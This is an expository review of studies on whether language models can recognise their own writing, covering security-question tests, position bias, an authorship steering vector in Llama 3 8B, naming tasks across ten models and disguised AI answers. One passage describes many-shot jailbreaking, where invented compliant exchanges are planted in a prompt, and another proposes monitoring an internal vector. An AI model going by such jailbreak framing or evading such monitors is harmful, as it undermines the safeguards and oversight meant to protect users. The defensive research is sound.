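On some questions a single model picked its own answer more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence of self-recognition than it appears, because all 18 paired verdicts on a question involve the same answer by the evaluator. If a model happens to write the answer it likes best, it will score close to 100% on that question even if it doesn't recognize the answer as its own.

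When the researchers read the answers to these questions, they often found clues to which model had written them. Llama 3 70B often opened with a compliment such as "What a great question!" Claude 3 Opus often refused or partly refused, and in one case declined to recite the alphabet song backwards because it might be under copyright. Other answers had unusual formatting. The researchers had GPT-4 mark every answer with a preamble or a refusal, then compared accuracy with and without those answers. The table shows the results for pairs of answers limited to 100 words.

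| Evaluator | Own answer picked, neither present | With a preamble | With a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 82% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 62% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Command R+ | 37% | 36% | 39% |

A stock phrase helps a model recognize its own answers only if the model connects the phrase with itself. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from its preambles, and when answers had no length limit, it did worse with them (24%) than without them (32%). Opus and Llama 3 70B stayed above chance even on plain answers, but both are strong models whose answers would often be chosen for their quality alone.

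The successful questions did not work for every model. Davidson and colleagues report that no more than five models scored above 70% on any question, although their table lists one question at each length setting on which six models reached 70%. Models did no better on their own questions than on those written by other models. So some questions suit particular models, but the models could not predict which ones.

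### Position bias and long answers

Claude 3 Opus tended to pick the last answer, and Llama 3 8B tended to pick the first. These biases grew as the answers got longer. Accuracy also changed with length, but not in a consistent direction. Gemini 1.0 Pro usually picked other models' answers but did better than chance in a middle range of lengths.

The researchers extend the score model to show how a growing bias can hide a real ability. Suppose the bias adds β to the score of the answer in the favored position. The model then picks its own answer with probability Φ((X + β)/√2) when that answer is in the favored position and Φ((X − β)/√2) when it is not. With X = 1 and no bias, accuracy is 76%. With β = 1, it is 92% in one order and 50% in the other, for an average of 71%. With β = 3, the average is 54%, although the model distinguishes the answers as well as before. Showing both orders stops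 the bias from favoring either answer, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

The model also predicts that choices against the bias are more often right, since only a large difference in scores can overcome it. With X = 1 and β = 1, a pick from the unfavored position is correct 86% of the time and a pick from the favored one 65%. Opus, which leaned towards the last answer, was indeed more accurate when it picked the first. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality.

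Newer models still have the problem with long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Position bias may therefore have hidden some self-recognition, especially with long answers. But it can't explain scores below 50%, so GPT-3.5's score of 30% against Opus must come from the answers themselves.

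### Recognition that the test could miss

The evidence for the "best answer" explanation comes mostly from the weaker models, because their own answer is usually not the best one. When Opus picks its own answer over GPT-3.5's, it may have recognized the answer, preferred it, or both. Separating recognition from preference requires comparing answers of equal quality.

St. Amand and colleagues estimated each evaluator's accuracy against equally rated rivals by fitting a line through its results and reading off the value where the difference in ratings is zero. In the paired presentation, 21 of 23 evaluator configurations (some models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning) scored above 50%, and for 17 of them the entire 95% interval was above 50%. The average was 60%. Qwen 3.0 80B reached 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Claude Opus 4.1 72%. Differences in ratings therefore don't fully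 explain these models' accuracy. But two models with equal ratings can still differ in quality on a particular task, and the study did not control for the length or correctness of the answers, so the accuracy above 50% doesn't necessarily come from models knowing their own style.

The results may also differ from those of the experiment on news summaries, where GPT-4 did well, because the material was different. Davidson and colleagues point out that the summaries were short and uniform, that the earlier study compared fewer models, and that the model versions may have differed.

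Good security questions do exist, so the test by Davidson and colleagues didn't fail for lack of them. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used 40 one-word replies to requests such as "Name a sound" to identify which of 94 models had written them, and was correct 92.5% of the time. But Parikh had a record of how often each model gives each reply, whereas the models in Davidson and colleagues' test had to know their own habits without one. They also had to state a verdict, and a model can react to its own text without saying so. G. and Lindsey found that larger instruct models have lower entropy while reading their own text than while reading other models' text, which a test of stated answers can't detect.

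The models in the 2024 test also had to write their questions in advance and could not follow up on an answer. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, let a model question an unknown partner, which was either a copy of itself or another model instructed to imitate it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the imitator, Claude Opus 4.6 judged correctly 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. Differences in ability may again explain part of this success, since the questioners often posed problems in mathematics, logic or science that a weaker imitator could fail. Opus could no longer tell Gemini from a copy of itself if Gemini had put even one question to such a copy beforehand.

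## Text length and an internal authorship signal in Llama 3 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether a model recognizes its own style or relies on surface cues such as length. They studied only Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is small and has public weights, so they could test it extensively at low cost and examine its activations. After they controlled for length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones, but mostly not from other models' texts. They also found a direction in its activations that they could add or subtract to make the model claim or deny writing almost any text.

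### Summaries and continuations

The researchers used three of the four datasets to test summaries. CNN/DailyMail and XSUM are the news collections from the GPT-4 experiment. Dolly contains instructions with human answers, and the researchers used the instructions that ask for a summary of a Wikipedia article or for information extracted from one.

The fourth dataset uses a continuation task from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues built in 2024. The model reads the opening of a human text, such as a passage from the EU AI Act or a Reddit post, and writes a plausible continuation. Later it has to tell its continuation from the real one. Ackerman and Panickssery consider this harder than recognizing summaries. Laine and colleagues had found the ability in several larger models but not in Llama 2 7B. Ackerman and Panickssery used longer excerpts than the original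 test to give their model more text to judge by. The continuations were about 400 tokens long, while the summaries had fewer than 100.

The researchers used 1,188 texts from Dolly and 1,000 from each of the other datasets. Besides the human texts, they collected texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, two Llama 2 models and the Llama 3 8B base model.

In the paired format, they showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the model gave its own text the higher probability. In the individual format, they counted the model as correct if it gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the other author's text. A general leaning towards "no" lowers both probabilities, so this measure mostly avoids response bias. Chance is 50% in both formats.

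### Picking the longer text

At first, the model picked its own text over the human one more often than chance on all four datasets. It also beat chance against other models on every dataset except SAD. The size of the effect surprised the researchers, and text length was part of the cause. On both news datasets, the model's summary was typically 1.5 times as long as the human one, and it was longer in 98% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs and 96% of the XSUM pairs. (The caption says "shorter", but this must be an error given the length ratios.) The model's continuations were typically 1.4 times as long as the real ones.

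The model used this difference to judge authorship. The longer its text was relative to the rival text, the more confidently it claimed authorship, with correlations of up to 0.31 on XSUM. The correlation was weakest for continuations, at only 0.03 against human text.

To remove the length cue, the researchers tried both keeping only pairs of equally long texts and trimming every text to the same number of characters. Trimming only the longer text in each pair would have created a new cue, because the model could have learned to spot texts that stopped abruptly. Both methods gave similar results, and the researchers used trimming because it left more texts.

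After trimming, the model could still pick its own text over the human one, though mostly less often. Its ability to tell its texts from those of other models disappeared or fell sharply, except for text by the base model, which sometimes degenerates and is then easy to rule out. On Dolly, trimming improved the score against humans because the human answers were longer than the model's, so picking the longer text had led it to the wrong one.

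Ackerman and Panickssery think this pattern makes sense if the model knows its own style. Developers post-train their assistants in similar ways, so the assistants' texts should be easy to tell from human writing and hard to tell from one another. But a model that identifies all AI writing as its own would produce the same pattern. Llama's success at telling its text from other models' text could have ruled this out, but most of that success disappeared when the texts were trimmed. The researchers then studied the model's activations using human text as the contrast, so the internal signal they found separates Llama's text from human text and may not be specific to Llama.

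### Whether length counts as self-knowledge

The Llama 3 8B base model failed on the trimmed texts, as the researchers had expected. It did even worse on the untrimmed news summaries, and the researchers traced part of this to length. The model's summaries were longer than the human ones, but it treated greater length as a sign that someone else had written the text.

This result led Ackerman and Panickssery to doubt their control for length. If detecting a difference in length isn't enough to pass, the instruct model must also have had information about whether its own texts tend to be longer or shorter. Its use of length might then reflect a real ability to recognize the kind of text it writes, in which case trimming removed part of the ability they wanted to measure.

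The Dolly results count against the idea that the model recognizes its own writing by knowing that it is wordy, though a wordy writer could reasonably do this. The model's own answers were shorter than the human ones, yet it was still more confident that longer texts were its own, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.63 depending on the rival author. The prompt contained the source article and the writer's instructions, so a model with accurate knowledge of its habits could have expected a short answer. It seems to have applied a fixed rule that the longer text is its own. A preference for long answers, which post-training can easily instill, would produce the same choices without any belief about authorship, as GPT-3.5's learned habit of picking longer summaries did.

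The contrast between the two models is also weak evidence. If each model had linked longer texts at random to either itself or another author, there would have been a one in four chance that the instruct model got the direction right and the base model got it wrong. Testing many pairs of base and instruct models would show whether post-training reliably corrects the direction. Another test would be to pair a model's texts with longer ones from a different model. A model that has learned how long its own texts usually are would then pick the shorter text as its own.

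### One text at a time

The table shows how accurately the model told its own text from human text in the individual format. For the last column, the researchers removed the article, the opening passage and the instructions from the prompt, so the model saw only the text it had to judge.

| Dataset | Instruct model | Base model | Instruct model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
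| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Dolly | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |

The instruct model beat chance on three of the four datasets, and the base model did not beat chance on any. The effects are modest. The p-values for the first two columns are consistent with about 400 comparisons per dataset, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The Dolly result is therefore compatible with either no ability or a small one.

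Ackerman and Panickssery use the base model to argue against a simpler explanation, that the instruct model only detects when a text doesn't sound human. The base model was also trained on a lot of human writing, so if that were enough, it should do as well as the instruct model. The base model's own texts may be harder to pick out because they sound more human than an assistant's, but the researchers report that it could barely tell the instruct model's texts from human ones either.

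Post-training exposes a model to its own style, but it also teaches the model to answer questions. A base model might detect the difference between the texts and still fail to express it as a "Yes" or "No", because it has had little practice answering questions about itself. Comparing base and instruct models therefore can't show whether a base model lacks the knowledge or only lacks practice at reporting it.

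Other studies found that a model's activations can contain information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models of similar size in the individual format. Averaged over several rival authors, accuracy was 39.4% for Qwen3 8B, 48.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 48.8% for a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. Response bias may partly explain these low accuracies, if the researchers scored each answer simply as right or wrong. Yet in Qwen3's final layer, the activations for its own texts formed a cluster clearly separate from those for texts by humans and by ChatGPT.

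*LLM Self-Recognition* gives a stronger result for human text. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as the model read one- or two-sentence news summaries, some its own and some written by humans. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.99, even when the model was given only the summary, without the prompt that produced it. However, the classifier's training texts were labeled by author, while a model in a self-recognition test receives no such labels. It has to detect a difference and also identify which text is its own, and the Llama 3 8B base model got the second part wrong when it used length.

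The last column of the table shows how much the model relied on context. Without the article and instructions, it was at chance on two of the summary datasets and significantly below chance on XSUM, where each text is a single sentence. Adding them raised its accuracy on XSUM by 20 points. Ackerman and Panickssery included this material partly so that the model could consider which facts it would have chosen, and they suggest that it used the context to override a misleading impression of the style. Alternatively, the model may have used the article to judge how good the summaries were and claimed the better ones, as Davidson and colleagues proposed for their models.

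The longer texts are better evidence for a cue in the writing itself. Removing the context made no difference for continuations, and the model was 62.3% accurate on a fifth dataset of answers to questions from the website Quora when it saw neither the question nor any explanation. It could hardly have judged how well a text did its task without knowing what the task was. It could still have recognized the text as AI writing in general, rather than as its own.

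### Testing perplexity as a cue

A model could also pass by choosing whichever text it finds easier to predict. In these datasets that was usually its own text, although the cross-entropy argument shows that it need not be. The median ratio of model-text perplexity to human-text perplexity was 0.91 on XSUM, 0.74 on Dolly and 0.53 on CNN/DailyMail. For continuations it was 0.11, and picking the text with the lower perplexity would have been correct in 99% of pairs.

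The model did not seem to claim whichever text was more predictable. For each pair, Ackerman and Panickssery compared the ratio of the two perplexities with the ratio of the probabilities that the model gave to having written each text. If the model claimed predictable texts, a lower perplexity ratio would go with a higher probability ratio, so the correlation would be negative. It was positive in 16 of 18 comparisons and never larger than 0.16. The only negative correlation that approached significance was −0.04, in the comparison with human continuations. When the model judged one text at a time, the researchers again found no link between perplexity and its answers. In most paired comparisons, the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

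This is good evidence that Llama 3 8B didn't simply claim the text it could predict more easily, but it doesn't exclude every cue based on prediction. A model might compare how surprising a text is to it with how surprising it would be to another reader, and that comparison need not correlate with raw perplexity. Later tests examine such comparisons by having a larger Llama model play different characters. Ackerman and Panickssery reach their own explanation, knowledge acquired in post-training, by ruling out alternatives, so its strength depends on how complete their list of alternatives is.

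### Building the authorship vector

The researchers then looked for the signal behind the model's answers. They searched for a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes "I wrote this" from "someone else wrote this". The residual stream is the running list of activations that each of the model's 32 layers reads and adds to.

The researchers began with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, for which the model had given confident and correct answers in the individual format. They asked about each text again in a new format, with answers such as "A) Someone else" and "B) Me". They varied the wording and made sure that "A" meant the model as often as it meant another author. The model answered about 68% of these prompts correctly. They kept only the 290 pairs for which it was right about both texts.

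For these pairs they recorded the activations at every layer for the last ten tokens of each prompt. Let aᵢ be the activations for the model's text in pair i and bᵢ those for the human text, at the same layer and position. The authorship vector is the average difference,

v = (1/290) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ),

which the researchers scaled to a length of 1. The averaging cancels much of what varies from pair to pair, such as the subject of the article, and keeps what consistently differs between the two cases.

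Some of the remaining difference could concern the answer's form. To remove it, the researchers gave the model simple prompts that told it to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words like "I" and "Someone". The differences between the activations for these answers gave them a nuisance direction n. With n scaled to a length of 1, they then computed

v′ = v − (v · n) n,

which subtracts from the authorship vector the part that points along n. To steer the model, they added a multiple of the result to the residual stream, replacing an activation h with h + αv′. A positive multiplier α should push the model towards claiming authorship and a negative one towards denying it.

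The researchers kept only correct answers, which limits how the vector can be interpreted. The model was about to claim every text of its own in the set and deny every human one, so the average difference mixes features of the model's writing with the decision to say "me". Including pairs in which the model claimed a human text or denied its own could have separated the two.

The researchers used the Tuned Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. The positive direction corresponded to "my", "I" and "match", and the negative direction to "their", "different" and "other". They also built a separate vector from each dataset and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vectors from the summary datasets were similar to each other (0.85 to 0.90), but the vector from continuations was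 only moderately similar to the others (0.49 to 0.51).

### Making the model claim or deny a text

Steering worked best at layers 14 to 16 with multipliers from 3 to 6. At those settings, the positive direction made the model claim it had written every text, and the negative direction made it deny writing any of them, regardless of the actual author. In much earlier layers the vector had little effect, and strong steering could make the output degenerate. After layer 16 the effect quickly faded. The effect also carried over to texts the researchers had not used to build the vector, including the Quora answers.

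The effect extended beyond yes/no and A/B questions. When asked who had written a news passage about election lawsuits, the model normally credited a journalist, but with positive steering it said it had written the passage itself. It also claimed to be Optimus Prime when the prompt described him as a humanoid robot by Tesla. With negative steering, it falsely denied being the AI assistant made by Meta. The vector therefore affects the model's statements about its identity as well as about who wrote a text.

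Steering makes the model say that it wrote a text whether or not it did, and doesn't improve its ability to recognize its own writing. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in the criterion, the threshold for saying "yes". Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to the steering vector. Their own method raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.7% to 66.2%, but the gain comes from labeled examples. The method uses them to infer the author from the activations, then edits the activations so that the model gives that answer.

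In a second, more informative intervention, Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the token before the answer. They call this coloring. Positive coloring made the model more likely to claim a text, and negative coloring made it more likely to deny it. In the paired format, coloring one of the two texts also made the model switch its choice. A shift of the threshold can't explain the switch, because it would affect both texts equally, and the model answers with a digit, not with "me" or "someone else". The vector must have changed how the model read the colored text.

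### Checks on what the vector carries

To test whether the vector only makes the model agree with things, the researchers steered the model while it answered an unrelated question, whether a text contained a person's name. Positive steering at layer 16 had no effect. Negative steering had a modest effect at high multipliers. The researchers suggest this is because the vector's opposite pole is "not self", which overlaps with negation in general.

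They also tried individual prompts in which the authorship answer competed with another cue. When they told the model that someone else had written a text and asked whether it agreed, positive steering made it answer "No", claiming the text rather than agreeing. But with the answers in the other order, steering couldn't overcome the model's existing bias towards one of them. The vector also kept some of the preference for the letter "A" that the nuisance step was meant to remove. In one example, the model had to pick the Roman numeral for one, and mild positive steering made it choose "A) V" over "B) I". These are single examples without error rates, so they show which confounds exist but not how large they are.

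The texts that activate the vector most strongly in the positive direction are cheerful, conversational passages, such as one on how donating socks shows people that we care. Those at the negative end are irritable forum replies and dense academic prose. The researchers note that the positive texts resemble what post-training encourages and the negative ones what it discourages. When they steered too strongly, the model began to repeat that it was "good". The vector may therefore partly encode the tone of a helpful assistant, which the model associates with itself but shares with many other models.

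To test whether the model uses the vector without steering, the researchers removed it from the activations at layer 16. The share of texts that the model claimed as its own fell from about 50% to under 30%, both for texts it had written and for human texts. The removal did not affect the unrelated tasks or the base model. This is better evidence of a causal role than steering, because it shows that something the model normally computes along this direction contributes to its claims. But since the claims fell for both kinds of text, the result mainly shows that the vector helps produce the answer "I wrote this".

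The evidence that the vector helps the model answer correctly is weaker. When the researchers removed it from the tokens of the texts themselves, the model became less confident in the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, depending on the dataset and format. If removing it had no effect, this would be about 50%. Texts by the model activated the vector more strongly than human texts did, in both the base and instruct models. The strength of this activation correlated with the claims only in the instruct model, and the correlations, between 0.11 and 0.15 in size, account for at most 2.4% of the variation.

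Ackerman and Panickssery infer that recognition happens in stages. Early layers, mainly 4 to 6, pick up features typical of an assistant's writing, even when the prompt doesn't mention authorship. Between layers 14 and 16, the instruct model uses this information to decide whether it wrote the text, which the base model doesn't do. This fits their measurements, and the base model's activations suggest that it has some of the relevant information but doesn't report it. However, the researchers did not trace how the early features lead to the later decision. G., who later worked on a larger Llama model, notes that their vector affects the model's claims but doesn't reveal the mechanism.

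### Limits of steering as evidence

A vector that controls a behavior isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Many directions in the residual stream barely affect the output, so adding any of them to a working vector gives another that works about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, derived this mathematically for small interventions and tested it on two models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 16. They steered for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and found that adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector made a negligible difference to the results. For sentiment, two extraction methods gave vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet their effects were nearly the same.

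They did not test authorship, and removing a direction, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, gives information that adding one doesn't. Still, the result means words like "my" and "I" in the Tuned Lens, or the cheerful texts at the positive end, may partly reflect components of the vector that have no effect. Other directions can also control whether a model claims authorship. G. found that a direction related to entropy could make the larger Llama model claim or deny writing nearly every summary. Unlike the authorship vector, the entropy direction never made the model claim a human summary when he applied it only to the text being judged.

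Ackerman and Panickssery suggest using their vector to defend against many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges where the model appears to comply with harmful requests. They propose adding the vector to text the model generates and subtracting it from text users enter, so that the model doesn't mistake the invented replies for its own. They haven't tested this. The defense wouldn't require self-recognition, because the software running the conversation already records who supplied which text. They also propose monitoring the vector to detect whether the model believes that it or a human is speaking, but this would depend on the vector's natural activation, which was only weakly related to the model's claims of authorship.

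## Ten models asked which of them wrote a text

In the 2024 studies, GPT-4 could often pick out its own news summaries, but none of ten models consistently found its own answers to security questions. In October 2025 Bai and colleagues tried to resolve this conflict by testing ten newer models. They used only texts written by language models, so an evaluator could not pass just by telling AI writing from human writing. They concluded that current models consistently fail to recognize their own text. This is probably right for most of the models they tested, but the accuracy figures the paper leads with are weak evidence for it.

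### One text, two questions

The ten models, most of which now have successors, were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The 20 prompts called for creative pieces, technical explanations and opinion essays, such as a day in the life of someone in a smart city. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, making two sets of 1,000 texts. The longer texts should have been easier to attribute because they offer more evidence of style.

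Every model then read all the texts without seeing the prompts behind them. In one task it answered yes or no to whether it had generated the text, and in the other it chose the author from a list of the ten models' names. The researchers repeated both tasks with a hint that one of the ten had written the text, in case the models had been considering other possible authors, but the results changed little.

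### What the yes/no answers can show

Mean accuracy on the yes/no question was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. Both are below the 90% that a model would get by always saying "no", and Bai and colleagues take this as evidence of failure. But a model can have some ability to recognize its own writing and still score below 90%, like the cautious evaluator in the earlier table. Only one text in ten is its own, so a model beats 90% only if it is right more than half the time when it says "yes".

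Gemini 2.5 Flash's lower accuracy on long texts accounts for more than a third of the drop in the mean. It scored only 11.4% on them, so it must have answered "yes" to at least 87% of the long texts it had not written. No other model answered "yes" to most of the long texts.

The researchers also report F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's claims that are right) with recall (the claim rate on its own texts):

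F1 = 2 × own texts claimed / (all texts claimed + own texts).

Every model had an F1 below 30%. This doesn't settle the question either, because F1 depends on how readily a model claims a text as its own. The eager evaluator from the same table has an F1 of 25%, while an equally able one that claims only 5% of its own texts has an F1 of 9%. Bai and colleagues treat 10% as chance level, but a model that answers "yes" every time gets an F1 of 18%.

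### Naming the author

The choice among ten names is better evidence because each model wrote exactly a tenth of the texts, so a model that ignores the text is right 10% of the time on average, whichever names it favors. Accuracy was 10.3% on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other. The higher figure is for the long texts in the paper's introduction but for the short texts in its results section. The p-values in the appendix are consistent with the introduction.

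The statistical tests treat each set as 1,000 answers, although the ten models gave 10,000. If all 10,000 were counted, 10.9% would be about three standard errors above chance. That would overstate the evidence, since the models all judged the same texts, and an advantage of under one percentage point is tiny anyway.

The guesses also favored GPT and Claude names, which received 94.0% of them on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones, although these families had written only 40% of the texts. Only five of the ten models named themselves on the short texts, and four on the long ones. A model that never names itself can't show self-recognition in this task. The 400 texts by the four GPT and Claude models still allow a partial test. Even if every correct guess had been about these texts, only 27% of the guesses about them would have been right, compared with 25% from picking among the four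 names at random.

The order of the list may have contributed, since the prompt lists the three GPT models first and Claude fourth, and the paper describes no shuffling. But order can't explain everything, because Grok 4 chose Claude over the three names above it.

### Denying everything and claiming too much

GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 almost never claimed a text in the yes/no task. A possible reason for GPT-5's answers appears in its written reasoning, which in one case leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty would be unwise. If a model answers "yes" only when it is certain, its answers reveal little about what it can detect. Bai and colleagues add that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition so that the models don't appear self-conscious, a possibility the researchers couldn't test.

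They also write that these four models kept high precision. If this means that the models were mostly right when they claimed a text, it would suggest that they can recognize their own writing but are cautious about claiming it. But with so few claims, a few lucky guesses could produce the same precision.

By contrast, GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all texts, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also claimed many that they had not written. In the naming task, GPT-4.1 consistently chose its own name. This may not show recognition, because the other models also chose GPT-4.1 unusually often, whoever the author was.

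Bai and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" ten times to check that it knew its own identity. Nine models named the right family every time, but GLM-4.5 said it was Claude in half of its answers. The researchers think this explains why GLM claimed too many texts as its own. It associated Claude with good writing and judged authorship largely by quality, so it could mistake a well-written text for its own.

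### Assumptions about prestigious models

Knowing their own names did not help the other nine models, and Bai and colleagues attribute this to how models rank model families. They studied the reasoning of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM as these models guessed who wrote the long texts. The four often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and credited good writing to them. Some of their reasoning relied on names alone. They took "mini" and "flash" as signs of a less capable model, and Claude expected Chinese models to have slightly different patterns.

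GPT-5 sometimes ruled itself out, reasoning that OpenAI had not released a model called GPT-5 and so the name on the list could not be real. A model's training data usually end before its release, so they may not mention the model by its final name. In another case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude based on the phrase "not merely X but Y". The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the long texts.

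These traces are limited evidence. The researchers had a language model classify them, and in one prompt they asked it directly whether the reasoning linked high quality to "top-tier models like GPT model, Claude model and Gemini model". This wording may have led the classifier to answer yes too often. The reasons the tested models stated may also differ from whatever produced their answers.

Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to claim the better text, and the ranking fits that habit. Suppose a model assumes that GPT or Claude wrote anything good. It will then deny good texts if it knows it is Qwen and claim them if it believes it is Claude. This would explain Qwen's denials and the overclaiming by Claude and GLM, but not why GPT-5, which belongs to a favored family, denied nearly everything.

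### Recognizing one's own family

Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, used a similar naming task to test whether a model can tell which model it is dealing with, and reached a more favorable conclusion. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families solved math problems, completed code, summarized news, chatted, and answered questions about elections and moral dilemmas. An identifier model then read one response and chose one of the five families or "cannot identify". Models were best at identifying their own family, which Choi and colleagues describe as strong self-recognition.

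The GPT models' scores don't support that description. Their highlighted result is an F1 of 0.37 for identifying GPT on math problems. Two of the nine target models were GPTs, so if each target contributed equally, an identifier that always answered "GPT" would have an F1 of 0.36 (precision 2/9, recall 1). In a check on four identifiers, the GPT models scored between 0.00 and 0.02 on every other family, as they would if they nearly always answered "GPT".

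Claude did better in the same check, scoring 0.42 on its own family and 0.41 on GPT, both higher than answers unrelated to the text should produce. It could apparently identify some authors, but it identified GPT's writing about as well as its own. When Choi and colleagues shuffled the options, most scores barely changed. This makes the order of the options a less likely cause of the similar bias in Bai and colleagues' results, though the two studies used different models.

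### Why other models are harder to tell apart than people

Bai and colleagues tested only whether models can tell their own text from other models' text. Llama 3 8B and the models in the news-summary experiment were all better at telling their own text from human text. Newer models have become very good at recognizing AI text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models each write 1,000 texts, then asked all of them whether these texts and 1,000 human ones came from a human or a machine. Mean F1, with machine text as the target, was 22.8% for the two oldest models and 93.1% for the eight from 2026.

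The models were not consistently better at detecting their own writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best detector, had an F1 of 93.9% on its own texts and at least 98.6% on those of each of the other 14 models. Yuan and colleagues found small advantages for some models and small disadvantages for others. If a model's own style stood out to it, its own texts should be the easiest for it to flag. Yuan and colleagues reused human texts and prompts from an earlier study by Ji and colleagues, which had found that models detect their own text better.

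There are three likely reasons why models resemble one another. One is that developers pretrain them on much the same text. This should make them harder to tell apart, but the text is mostly human, so on its own it would also make them resemble people. This reason has the weakest evidence of the three, because developers rarely publish their training data in full and none of these experiments varied the data while keeping everything else the same.

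Similar post-training can explain both halves of the pattern, because it moves models away from ordinary human writing in roughly the same direction. It would also explain why models from different companies preferred the same answers in the security-question test. The detection results in Yuan and colleagues' study are also consistent with this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro could separate human writing from the texts of each of the 14 other models, which came from nine companies. The detectors commonly gave structured and generic writing as their reason for suspecting a machine.

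Models are also trained on one another's output, either because developers use it deliberately or because it has spread across the web. GLM identified itself as Claude, which is a sign of such training, though it doesn't show whether the training was deliberate. GPT-5's remark about Claude's favorite phrases suggests that it was trained on text labeled as Claude's, or that it made up the connection. Bai and colleagues consider both possibilities.

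Exposure to another model's output can make a model write more like the other, but it also teaches the model what the other's writing looks like. Choi and colleagues looked for the second effect and found that identifiers were 33.8% accurate when the target had come out before their training data ended and 14.9% when it had come out later. Choi and colleagues also suggest that GPT was easier to identify than other families because its output is common in training data.

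The difference may instead arise because the two groups contain different identifiers. The training data for GPT-4o mini and the two Llama models ends before any of the targets came out, so these models can appear only in the low-scoring group. The high-scoring group includes newer models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models, which may be better at the task. A fairer test would compare the same identifier on older and newer targets.

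Separate classifiers trained on labeled examples can often identify which model wrote a text. The texts therefore contain information that the models in these tests did not use.

### Telling one's own continuation from a human's

*AwarenessBench* returns to the easier comparison, between a model's own text and the real one. Li and colleagues gave 18 models the continuation task from the Situational Awareness Dataset, adapted to 600 questions on which chance is 50%. Each model continued passages from their first 128 characters, and the researchers labeled its continuation and the real one as the work of two entities. In one version, the model had to say which entity it was. In the other, it saw a new pair of texts and had to match each to the right entity.

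Only the first version is about whether a model can identify itself. A judge that wrote none of the texts could pass the second by comparing styles, so that version tests what Ackerman and Panickssery call discriminability. A model could pass even the first by assuming that the AI-sounding text is its own.

The score for humans is also hard to interpret. Three people answered every question correctly in a pilot, so the researchers left the task out of the main study of 36 people and assigned humans a score of 100%. The pilot participants presumably had not written the human continuations themselves. If so, their answers show that they could tell human text from AI text, not that they could recognize their own writing.

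Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on all 15 abilities in the benchmark, so it did better than chance on recognition. The other 17 models each scored 50 or below on at least one ability, though not necessarily recognition.

### Writing that hides its source

If models recognize their text by its default style, they should fail to recognize it when the style changes. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, 2025) tested this with questions from computer science courses. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 25 questions twice, once normally and once with instructions to avoid sounding like an AI by varying their sentences and adding colloquialisms and small imperfections. The three models then judged whether each of these answers, and each of 25 human-written texts from before 2020, came from an AI or a human.

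The evaluators labeled 92% to 100% of the normal answers correctly. The table shows how many of 25 texts each one labeled correctly in the other conditions.

| Evaluator | Human texts | Disguised GPT-4 answers | Disguised Claude answers | Disguised Gemini answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 22 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 21 | 4 | 1 |

Gemini labeled 24 of its own 25 disguised answers as human, and Claude labeled 21 of its own as human. GPT-4 correctly labeled 22 of its own as AI, but this proves little because it also labeled 22 of the 25 human texts as AI. The human texts came from textbooks, papers and teaching materials, so their formal style may explain these errors. Burger and colleagues collected the answers by hand and tested each text only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

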